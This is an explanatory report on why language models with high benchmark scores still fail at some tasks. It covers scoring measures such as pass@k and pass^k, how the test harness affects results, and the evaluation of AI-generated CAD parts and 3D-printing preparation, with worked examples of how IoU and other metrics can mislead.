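# Where leading language models still fail despite high benchmark scores

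## What an uneven capability profile is and how models are scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text, and usually images, to respond appropriately to whatever a user gives it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies sell access to these models, which people use to write software, analyse documents and answer questions. Leading models perform strongly on some tasks but fail on others that people find no harder. Researchers call this an uneven capability profile, or jaggedness.

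Two announcements from late November 2026 illustrate an uneven capability profile. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it.

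Four days after Alpöge's announcement, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presented a Google DeepMind test of elementary questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

### Uneven compared with what

Calling a capability profile uneven implies a comparison. People who write about language models use the word for at least three different comparisons, and each needs its own evidence.

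Models are most often called uneven because they fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) builds its account on this comparison with human difficulty and calls jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept. Because individual people also have uneven skills, the paper proposes using a group's performance as the baseline, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. A model counts as smooth if its peaks and valleys match the group's. The choice of group matters because an organic chemistry answer that looks superhuman beside the average adult's may look ordinary beside a chemist's.

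Evidence for this kind of unevenness has to include measurements of human performance. The mug question comes from a test with such measurements. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly.

A model can also be uneven across similar tasks. It may solve one problem every time but fail a close variant with other objects or a different layout. Kelly and colleagues expect this to confuse and frustrate people trying to work out where a model is worth deploying, since success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next. Showing this unevenness requires no human baseline, only pairs of closely similar tasks. Such pairs can be hard to construct, because a small change of wording can make a question harder for everybody.

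A model's performance in one area can also be compared with its own average. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields such as chip design, law and biology. But they judged it bad at software engineering, one of the eleven fields.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Imagine a model that scores 90% on both olympiad mathematics and counting objects in photographs. Its performance is even relative to its own average but very uneven relative to people's, since almost anyone can count the objects and almost nobody can solve the olympiad problems. On GDPx, by contrast, Astra scores below its own average in software engineering, but that alone gives no reason to think that a person without training would find those tasks easy. A model that solves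 a puzzle but fails a reworded copy is inconsistent on similar tasks. If people also struggle with the reworded copy, that inconsistency isn't evidence of a mismatch with what people find difficult.

### How the idea developed

Morris and colleagues trace the observation that AI capabilities are uneven to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while low-level perception took a great deal. They also cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

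The image of a jagged edge comes from a field experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some of the consultants did 18 realistic tasks, all part of developing a new product, that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's ability. Compared with those without AI, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

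Other consultants received a business case that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's ability, although it looked about as hard as the other tasks. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Because the researchers deliberately chose such a case, the result can't be used to estimate how common these tasks are. It does show that they exist and that skilled professionals do not reliably notice when a task is beyond the model's ability. The experiment also measured the performance of people using a model rather than that of the model alone.

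In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, named the pattern "jagged intelligence". His example was that models could solve complex mathematical problems yet assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to develop together from childhood, so that someone who can do a hard task can usually do an easy one.

By January 2026, jaggedness had a more formal definition. Morris and colleagues describe it as strong spikes of ability in some domains alongside continuing deficiency in others. That wording alone would also cover a model that merely falls below its own average in some domains, but they measure only departures from the human pattern, and express these as a profile and a single index.

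*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different term, "ability inversion", for a model that looks strong on advanced tasks but is unreliable on basic operations such as counting. This is a stronger claim than jaggedness because it implies that the basic skills are the weaker ones. Kaggle, the data-science platform that hosts the DeepMind test, still used Karpathy's phrase in its own announcement in November 2026, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

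### How a benchmark turns outputs into a score

Most of the evidence about these profiles comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. The tester sends each task to the model in a set format, and a grader decides whether the output is correct. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

The grading method depends on the task. A short program can compare a numerical or multiple-choice answer with the answer key, and testers can run code against a set of tests. Free text is harder to grade, so testers often give it to a second language model. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, uses this method. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the key. The benchmark's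 maintainers acknowledge that results vary slightly with the judging model and its prompt.

A benchmark also has to be hard enough to separate the models it compares. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) built Humanity's Last Exam because models had passed 90% on popular tests of general knowledge, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Once every leading model scores near the top, the remaining differences carry little information about ability, and some of the errors may come from faults in the test rather than from the models.

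Experts re-graded six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) and found flaws in every one, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Together, these flaws had led the benchmarks to substantially understate what the models could do on well-posed problems. An apparent weakness in a model's profile may therefore be due to an error in the answer key, and anyone who reports a failure should first check that the expected answer is right.

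Even a sound score does not show why a model failed. Fang and colleagues call most benchmark scores descriptive but not diagnostic. A model that fails a reasoning problem may have trouble with the reasoning, with keeping track of earlier information, or with combining the two.

### One attempt or several

Language models usually generate their output with an element of chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A score depends on what the tester does about this. Three measures are common:

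- **pass@1** is the share of tasks the model solves on a single attempt.
- **pass@k** is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.
- **pass^k** is the share it solves on every one of k attempts.

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt at a task with probability 0.9, independently of its other attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − 0.1^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is 0.9^k. For k = 8, pass@k is almost 1, because the chance of eight failures in a row is one in a hundred million. But pass^k is only 0.43, so the model has a 57% chance of failing at least once.

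The gap between the two also depends on how a model's errors are spread across the tasks, which pass@1 does not show. Each of the three imaginary models below solves 90% of tasks on a single attempt.

| How the errors spread | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds with probability 0.9 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.43 |
| Half the tasks always succeed, the rest with probability 0.8 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.58 |
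| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, the tenth never does | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If attempts are independent and the average success rate is 0.9, pass^8 cannot fall below 0.43, and it equals 0.43 only if the model is equally likely to fail on every task. The last model in the table may well be the easiest for a user to work with, because it fails only on certain tasks, which the user can learn to avoid. The model in the top row can do every task, but it does none of them reliably.

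The true probability for a real model is unknown, so testers estimate it from repeated runs. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If a model succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the failure. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore one third, while the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

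Published results often lead with the more flattering number. In the physics audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on pass@4 for every corrected set of problems. However, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* recommends mean@4, the average success rate over the four attempts, as the better guide to how reliably the model answers on a single attempt.

Which measure matters in practice depends on whether wrong outputs can be detected. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that passes, which makes pass@k close to the right measure. No comparable tool checks a count of coffee mugs. If a company runs a model on thousands of such images without human review, every wrong answer ends up in the results, so pass^k is the better measure.

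### The harness

The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs the code it writes and lets it try again. Without a harness, the model receives one request and gives one reply. A typical harness sends the model the user's request with a list of the tools it may use. If the model replies with code, the harness runs it and returns the result or the error message. The model then revises its work, and the exchange continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

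A model's score can depend on the set-up in which it is tested. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. It achieved this score only in a special set-up with what the article calls a provider adapter. Morris and colleagues distinguish measuring a model alone from measuring the whole system with its tools and interface. They point out that people also work with calculators and search engines, so comparing an unaided model with an unaided person may not reflect how either works in practice.

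The contrast between the Riemann hypothesis and the coffee mugs needs the same caution. An expert mathematician produced the proof working with Claude, in a language that allows mechanical checking. The models that took the DeepMind test had no web search and could not run code, according to Faisal. Kelly and colleagues deliberately excluded tools so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. The two cases show a wide gap between the achievements and failures of current AI, but they do not show that one system, in one configuration, produced both.

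Reports of failures also go out of date quickly. Morris and colleagues list a human average of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, above the human average.

A documented failure applies to a particular model, harness and date, and a useful report names all three. An invented example is "GPT-5.5, without tools, miscounted the mugs in two of four runs in June 2026." Someone else could repeat that test on a newer model to see whether the failure was still there, but they couldn't do so with a claim as general as "AI cannot count."

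## Building a CAD model from a description, a picture or a drawing

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to define an object precisely enough that someone can manufacture it. They usually produce a parametric model, a solid defined by editable dimensions and operations, not only by its surface. To enlarge a hole from 15 mm to 16 mm, the engineer changes one number and the software rebuilds the part.

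Language models were bad at building CAD models in spring 2026. By mid-September, one had scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a benchmark that had documented the weakness in detail. This is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell how many of the parts would be usable, because the usual ways of comparing a generated solid with the correct one can give high scores despite errors that would make a real part useless.

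The language model first reads the request, chooses how to represent the part and writes a program. Software then runs the program to produce a solid, which a person or another program compares with the target.

### Reading the request

A request in words can describe how a part looks or how to build it. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds of description and gives a sample of each, apparently for the same part. The first describes a box 80 mm long, 50 mm wide and 30 mm high, with vertical edges rounded to a 2 mm radius and a 15 mm circular opening centred 20 mm from the shorter edge. The second lists steps: sketch a rectangle, extrude it (pull the flat outline up into a solid), cut a circle through it, and round the edges.

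Both kinds of description should define identical geometry, but these two samples don't quite agree. The first gives no depth for the opening. The second rounds the corners to 5 mm in the sketch, then calls for a 2 mm rounding of the same edges. It also places the hole 20 mm and 25 mm from the "face origin". If the origin is a corner of the top face, the hole sits midway across the block. If it is the centre of the face, the hole's centre falls on the long edge, so half the hole lies outside the block. A human designer would probably ask which one the customer wanted, but a model given this prompt in a test would have to guess.

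Pictures show a part's shape but not its size. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four rendered views of each part, scaled so that its longest side had length 1. A model can work out the part's proportions from these views, but not its dimensions in millimetres.

An editing task in the same benchmark shows how much the numbers matter. Each model received a working CAD program and a written instruction to change one feature. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, in its extended reasoning mode, closed an average of 86.5% of the gap between the original shape and the target. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a picture of the target, every model's score fell to nearly zero.

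An engineering drawing contains both the shape and the dimensions, so it is usually the most complete of the three kinds of request. The model still has to match every number to the right edge.

### Choosing a representation and writing the program

Early AI tools for 3D modelling typically produced a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles. A mesh can look right and is good enough for a figurine, but it doesn't store a hole's diameter as a number that can be edited. The dimensions of parts made this way are also inevitably wrong, as Stevenson (2026) points out in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*.

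The alternative is to generate the steps that build the part. Older research systems used command sequences, compact lists in a special format that mostly contain sketches and extrusions. Newer work generally has the model write ordinary code, often in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. The block with its hole, leaving out the rounded edges, takes a few lines:

```python
part = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
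    .box(80, 50, 30)           # length, width, height in mm
    .faces(">Z").workplane()   # work on the top face
    .center(-20, 0)            # 20 mm from one short edge
    .hole(15)                  # diameter; goes right through
)
```

Wang and colleagues had the same models build the same simple parts as CadQuery programs and as command sequences. On the easiest level, 11.1% of GPT-5.2's CadQuery outputs were invalid, meaning that the program failed to run or produced no usable solid, compared with 32% of its command sequences. For Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, the figures were 13.7% and 43%.

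Their explanation is that language models are trained on a lot of Python and can reuse that knowledge, while a specialised command format is largely new to them. CadQuery's operations also have names close to the words in a request, such as "box" and "hole". The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the two formats differ in other ways too. Regardless of training, CadQuery also has the advantage of direct operations for sweeps (dragging an outline along a path) and lofts (blending one outline into another), which the older command formats lacked.

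### Running the program and measuring the solid

When the program runs, the CAD library either builds a solid or returns an error. Wang and colleagues allowed up to three retries with the error message and kept the best output, so an example counted as invalid only if every attempt failed. That makes their invalidity figures closer to pass@4 than to pass@1, and a user who takes the first reply should expect worse. (Their section on limitations calls the tests single-turn, which is hard to square with the retries.)

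If a solid comes out, the tester compares it with a reference. Most studies report these measures:

- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together: IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that do not overlap score 0.
- **Chamfer distance (CD)** compares surfaces. The tester scatters points over both, giving sets P and Q, and measures how far each point is from the nearest point of the other set: CD = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) Σ d(q, P). Lower is better.
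- **Invalidity rate (IR)** is the number of invalid outputs divided by the number of all outputs.

To calculate IoU, a program normally divides space into small cubes called voxels and counts how many of them each shape fills. Wang and colleagues used a grid with 256 voxels along each side, while Zhang and colleagues used 64.

### Errors that barely change the score

Suppose a model builds the 80 × 50 × 30 mm block but leaves out the hole. The solid block has a volume of 120,000 mm³. The hole would have removed π × 7.5² × 30, or about 5,300 mm³, so the correct part has a volume of about 114,700 mm³. The correct part lies entirely inside the solid block, so the IoU is 114,700 / 120,000, or about 0.956.

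Now suppose the hole is there but 2 mm out of place. Each shape then contains a crescent of about 900 mm³ that the other lacks. The shared volume is about 113,800 mm³, the combined volume about 115,600 mm³, and the IoU about 0.984. Both parts score above 95%, but both are scrap if a shaft or a screw has to pass through that hole.

IoU can also give a mostly correct model a low score. A plate modelled 1 mm thick instead of 2 mm scores 0.5, even if its outline and all its holes are perfect. IoU weights errors by volume, which has little to do with whether a feature matters.

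Chamfer distance has the same weakness on bulky parts. The wall of the missing hole makes up only about 8% of the correct part's surface, and most points on it are within a centimetre of some surface of the solid block. If the longest side has length 1, leaving out the hole adds less than 0.01 to the distance, compared with GPT-5.2's average distance of 0.044 on the easiest parts in Text2CAD-Bench. The benchmark also scales all shapes to the same size before measuring, so an exact half-size copy of the block would have a perfect Chamfer distance.

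Detail finer than a voxel has almost no effect on the IoU. When a grid with 64 voxels per side is fitted to an M8 bolt 60 mm long, each voxel is about 0.9 mm wide, which is more than the depth of the bolt's thread.

### Scores that leave out the failures

Text2CAD-Bench, published in May 2026, contains 600 examples at four levels. The first level has simple shapes, and the second combines shapes and adds standard features. The third requires sweeps, lofts, hollow shells and freeform surfaces, and the fourth has 100 real-world designs, such as medical devices and consumer products. When the prompts described an object's appearance, 11.1% of GPT-5.2's outputs were invalid on the first level, 20% on the second and 68% on the third. Its IoU, which measures the overlap between the generated and reference shapes, fell from 0.59 to 0.23.

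Most of the other general-purpose models did as badly on the third level or worse. Google's Gemini 3 Flash is the exception, with only 12.8% invalid. But two of its second-level figures are identical to those of GLM-4.7, which suggests a copying error in the table, so the exception may not be real.

IoU and Chamfer distance can only be measured on a solid. Wang and colleagues calculated them only for valid outputs, as most researchers do, so a model that fails on the hard parts is graded only on the easy ones. When DeepSeek-V3.2 switched from CadQuery to command sequences on level 1, its average IoU rose from 0.54 to 0.71, but its invalidity rate rose from 13.3% to 67.3%. The higher average therefore covers only about a third of the parts.

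A simple correction is to give every invalid output an IoU of zero, by multiplying the average IoU of the valid outputs by their share of all outputs. The table shows the corrected results for both benchmarks.

| Model and test | Invalid | IoU, valid outputs only | IoU, invalid as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, level 1, CadQuery | 13.3% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, level 1, command sequences | 67.3% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
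| GPT-5.2, level 1, CadQuery | 11.1% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, level 3, CadQuery | 68.0% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI o3, BenchCAD | 94.4% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, BenchCAD | 6.0% | 0.27 | 0.26 |

DeepSeek's score, which had appeared to rise, instead falls by half. OpenAI's o3 has the highest IoU of any general-purpose model in the BenchCAD paper, but its score falls almost to zero.

Scoring a failed program as zero is right for measuring how much a model delivers. It is less suitable for comparing the shapes themselves, because it mixes programs that crash with programs that build the wrong thing. To compare shapes, a tester can use only the parts that both set-ups managed to build. Wang and colleagues mention both remedies and warn readers about the DeepSeek figures. They also have evidence that survivorship isn't the whole reason for CadQuery's advantage. On level 2, Claude Sonnet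 4.5 produced fewer invalid outputs with command sequences than with CadQuery (38% against 43.7%), but its IoU was still lower (0.22 against 0.48).

Some of the paper's other conclusions look weaker once you count the failures. The paper reports that step-by-step descriptions work better than descriptions of appearance on level 3, because several models had a lower Chamfer distance with the steps. But GPT-5.2's invalidity rate was higher with the steps, 74% against 68%, so the lower distance comes from a smaller group of parts. On level 4, where a second AI model graded pictures of the results, MiniMax-M2.1 got the best marks on three of the five questions about features, even though it had failed to produce a solid for 81% of the designs.

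A low invalidity rate can also mislead on its own. Text2CAD, a system trained specifically for CAD, produced invalid output for only 2% of level 3 prompts, but the shapes it built were nearly always wrong, with an IoU of 0.04.

### Where the models went wrong on standard parts

BenchCAD, also from May 2026, has 17,900 parts in 106 families such as gears, springs, brackets and fasteners. Experts wrote a program to generate the parts in each family, and about half of the families take their dimensions from published engineering standards. In the main task, a model was given four views of a part and had to write CadQuery code that reproduced it. The model was instructed to output only code, so it could not run its program or look at the result.

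Under these conditions, no general-purpose model that produced a reasonable share of working programs had an IoU above 0.28. Most of the programs ran. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a solid for 94% of the parts, so it failed mainly by building the wrong shape.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,400 questions with numerical answers, such as how many teeth a gear has, and asked each one twice, once with pictures of the part and once with its CadQuery code. The best score was 0.587 with pictures and 0.838 with code, so models were much better at reasoning about a part when they had its definition in text. The baseline model, which may have been GPT-4o, scored 0.375 with a blank image, where it would still be expected to guess some answers.

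The pictures therefore raised the score by only about 0.21 over guessing. On questions about engineering proportions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.426 with pictures and 0.418 with a blank image.

The individual failures are easier to picture than the averages:

- **A hex-head bolt.** GPT-5.3 produced the body of the bolt but left out the thread and the chamfer (the bevelled edge) on the head.
- **A twisted bracket.** The model produced two brackets at right angles with no twisted section between them. CadQuery has an operation that twists an outline as it extrudes it, and the program never called it.
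- **A coil spring.** The German standard DIN 2095 requires closed and ground ends, where the coils tighten and finish flat so that the spring can stand upright. The model made an even helix from end to end, with the wrong cross-section.

Another part, a bearing cap, had many correct features but was extruded in the wrong direction. This happened often with parts whose base sketch did not lie on the ground plane. When Zhang and colleagues rotated GPT-4o's solids to find the best match during scoring, the average IoU for such parts rose by more than 0.2. For a single part, the user can fix the error by rotating it.

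Missing operations were also common. In one sample, 70 reference programs used a chamfer, and GPT-5.3 used one in only 8.6% of those cases. It used extrusion in 83.3% of the cases that required it. A program can sometimes produce the same shape with other operations, so a missing operation does not prove that the solid is wrong. But without a chamfer operation in the program, an engineer cannot change the bevel later by editing that operation.

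Training quickly reduced these weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones, on BenchCAD parts. Its IoU rose from 0.003 to 0.752, well above the scores of all the large general-purpose models. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar parts. On ten families kept out of training, its IoU was 0.46, compared with 0.76 for a version also trained on those families. A high score on BenchCAD can therefore come from practice on the same kinds of part.

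### Testing each requirement instead of the overall shape

Comparison with one reference solid can also penalize correct answers, because many requests allow more than one. If someone asks for a four-legged table without giving dimensions, a tall table and a low one are both correct, but at least one of them will score badly against the reference.

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from software engineering. It turns the request into a set of small programs that each check one property of the solid and return pass or fail. For the block, one test could check that the solid measures 80 × 50 × 30 mm, another that it contains a cylindrical hole 15 mm across, and a third that the hole's axis is 20 mm from the short edge. The part without a hole would fail, despite its IoU of 0.956. An invalid output fails every test, so it still counts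 in the average.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the tests. To check whether they were strict enough, Mallis and colleagues made faulty versions of each correct part, for example with the hole off-centre or split into several small ones, and had the model revise the tests until they caught the faults. The researchers then tried the tests on new faults not used in the revision. The tests caught 79% of these for detailed requests and 73% for loosely worded ones, so a part that passes can still be wrong.

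Even so, the test results match people's judgement better than the older measures do. Five people judged 125 generated parts, and Mallis and colleagues checked how well each measure separated the parts the majority accepted from those the majority rejected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Chamfer distance scored 0.674 and the tests 0.848.

The benchmark covers 200 parts, each with a detailed request and a loosely worded one. Its results also show the effect of tools and retries. The table gives results for the detailed requests.

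| Model and set-up | Invalid | Requirements met | Parts passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ten worked examples, no feedback | 17.5% | 71.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with error messages | 0% | 83.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with error messages and pictures | 2.5% | 82.2% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten worked examples, no feedback | 15.5% | 74.4% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with error messages | 0% | 87.4% | 58.0% |
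| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing and running its own tests | 0% | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Running the code and returning the error messages to the model eliminated invalid outputs, but for GPT-5.2 the share of fully correct parts rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The model gets an error message only when the program crashes, so it gets none for a mistake like leaving the hole out of a block.

Pictures of the result made almost no difference. *CadQuery vs OpenSCAD for AI-generated functional parts* (ModelRift, 2026) reports a similar result from a September trial with six AI agents and three printable parts, in which the renders "caught nothing that mattered". The trial was small and ModelRift sells an AI modelling tool, but the result is plausible because a hole 2 mm out of place is hard to see in a picture and easy to find by measuring.

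Claude benefited most from tests it wrote for itself. GPT-5.2 gained less, going from 48% to 51.5%. Some of Claude's advantage may be an artefact, because Claude had also written the benchmark's tests and might read an unclear request the same way both times.

### Scores in late 2026

On 16 September, Stevenson reported in Fabbaloo, a 3D printing news site, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.9% on BenchCAD. Scores earlier in the year had been in the low twenties.

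The benchmark then changed as well. BenchCAD, the group that maintains it, had frozen the original as version 1.0, scored by voxel IoU, and was preparing a successor in which models could use tools and revise their work over several turns. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 20 November 2026) describes version 2.1, whose core test has 100 cases covering six tasks, including wiring circuit boards and rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings.

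| Published | Model | Test and set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0, pictures to code, no tools | 0.279 (IoU) |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Pictures to code, with tools | 84.3% |
| 16 September | GPT-6 Astra | Parts from views; version and tools not stated | 95.9% |
| 20 November | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, in Claude Code | 0.444 |
| 20 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, in Claude Code | 0.835 |
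| 20 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, standard harness | 0.754 |

Few of these rows are comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% in AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026), a page that collects published scores, but 0.444 on version 2.1. The second score is lower because the test had become harder and broader. For the same reason, Astra's 95.9% and Fable 5.2's 0.835 do not show that Astra is better at CAD.

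The two scores for Fable 5.2 come from different harnesses, the benchmark's own and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run code. Stevenson links the higher score to the model's ability to inspect and rerun its work. That may be right, but BenchCAD warns against comparing scores across harnesses, so the gap of 0.081 does not measure what the tools contribute. The sound comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, where the score nearly doubled.

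Stevenson writes only that the benchmark measures results geometrically, but the description fits version 1.0. If the 95.9% is an average IoU with invalid outputs counted as zero, at most 8.2% of the parts can have had an IoU of 0.5 or less, since a larger share would have made the average lower. On that assumption, two of the failures from May, programs that don't run and solids with the wrong overall shape, must have become uncommon. An even helix in place of a proper spring would usually score badly too, because thin coils that are slightly misaligned hardly overlap.

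Astra's parts could have a good number of missing chamfers, shallow threads and misplaced holes despite the published score. If every part had lacked a hole like the one in the block, the average would have been 0.956, almost exactly the score reported. There is no reason to think every part had this flaw, but Stevenson gives no breakdown by family or feature that would show how common such errors were.

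Familiarity with the test may also have helped. The parts of version 1.0 have been public since May, and the experiment with Qwen showed how much a model gains from training on the same families. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on them. BenchCAD has planned a harder edition with private test parts, which would help show whether familiarity raised the scores.

Fable 5.2 still lost about a quarter of the available score on version 2.1 in the standard harness. The total includes assemblies and circuit boards as well as single parts, so it does not show how much of the loss comes from single parts.

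Evidence from finished objects agrees with the scores. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the models it tested a little over a year earlier struggled to design components that fit together. In November 2026 the company reported that Claude had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without fixes to their circuitry.

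## Preparing a part that prints, fits and holds

Once a CAD model works, someone still has to export it to a file of triangles, check the file, decide which way up to print the part, convert the file into machine instructions, print the part and measure it. The most common 3D printers build parts from melted plastic filament, laid down through a nozzle layer by layer, and the result never matches the design exactly.

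Ordinary programs already do much of this work well. A language model is more useful for steps that require knowing what the part is for.

| Step | What a language model can do | What an ordinary program does better | How a fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to a mesh | Write the export command, choose units and resolution | Turn the surface into triangles | The part opens at the wrong size, or round holes have flat sides |
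| Check the mesh | Explain an error and correct the CAD code | Find gaps and reversed triangles | The software reports an error, or layers are missing |
| Choose orientation and supports | Weigh strength against supports and appearance | Find the overhanging surfaces | Undersides sag, or the part splits along a layer |
| Slice into layers | Suggest settings for a material | Calculate every path of the nozzle | Thin walls are missing from the preview |
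| Generate and check G-code | Find the permitted settings in the printer's manual | Write the commands, compare numbers with limits | The plastic does not stick, or the nozzle hits the part |
| Print and measure | Say which dimensions matter, then revise the design | Calculate the deviations | Parts jam, rattle or break |

### From a solid to a mesh

An STL file, the traditional format for 3D printing, is a list of triangles. It stores no units, so a part drawn in inches can open 25.4 times too small. The newer 3MF format records the units and can hold several parts with their materials.

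Triangles are flat, so the export turns every round hole into a polygon. If the corners of the polygon lie on the true circle, the middle of each side is too close to the centre by r(1 − cos(180°/n)), where r is the radius and n the number of sides. For a 10 mm hole with 16 sides, the error is about 0.1 mm, enough to spoil a close fit. With 64 sides, it is 0.006 mm.

The mesh must also be watertight, with a surface that closes completely. Otherwise the software cannot determine which points are inside the part and need plastic. A program can test for this by counting the triangles that share each edge. Every edge in a watertight mesh belongs to exactly two triangles, and an edge that belongs to only one borders a gap.

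A gap can be invisible on screen. Nielsen (2026), in *Preview works, but parts missing from render*, described a part that looked right in the preview of OpenSCAD, a program for modelling with code. When OpenSCAD built the solid, the round section disappeared and an error said "mesh is not closed". The part worked again once Nielsen reduced its curves to 51 or fewer segments.

A watertight mesh can still be the wrong part. The 80 × 50 × 30 mm block without its hole is watertight, so it would pass this check.

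### Overhangs and thin walls

A printer has to lay each line of plastic on something that supports it. If the layers are 0.2 mm high, a surface leaning 45° from the vertical moves outwards by 0.2 mm per layer, and a line of plastic 0.45 mm wide still rests mostly on the line below. At 70° it moves outwards by 0.55 mm, so the new line has nothing under it. The slicer, the program that cuts the mesh into layers, finds these overhangs from the angle of each triangle in the mesh and can add supports, temporary columns that the user breaks off after printing.

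Turning the part over may remove the need for supports but make it weaker. Plastic bonds less strongly between layers than within one, so a coat hook printed upright can snap under a load that the same hook printed on its side would carry. A mesh contains no information about the load, but a language model that has the original request can at least consider that the part is a coat hook.

If a wall is much thinner than the line of plastic the nozzle lays down, the slicer may leave it out. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) shows a mechanical part that came out different from its design for this reason. The slicer's preview usually shows that the wall is missing, so checking it before printing can catch the problem.

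### Writing and checking G-code

The slicer produces G-code, a list of simple commands for the machine. For example, `G1 X60 Y20 E1.5 F1800` moves the nozzle in a straight line to X = 60 and Y = 20 at 1,800 mm per minute while feeding in 1.5 mm of filament. If the line is 40 mm long, 0.45 mm wide and 0.2 mm high, it needs 3.6 mm³ of plastic, which is 1.5 mm of standard 1.75 mm filament. The slicer repeats this calculation for every line in the part, and there is little reason to give that job to a language model.

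*GLLM* (2025) notes that slicers don't cover milling and drilling. It uses open language models to turn plain instructions into G-code for cutting machines and to correct the output. Early results in this area were poor. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a test in which GPT-4 produced more correct tool paths than GPT-3.5 but was limited to simple operations such as drilling.

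*Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) reviews a test of six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on debugging, changing and understanding G-code for 3D printing. Their performance varied widely. The review also reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better than open models at finding anomalies in G-code. All of these models are more than two years old, so the results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

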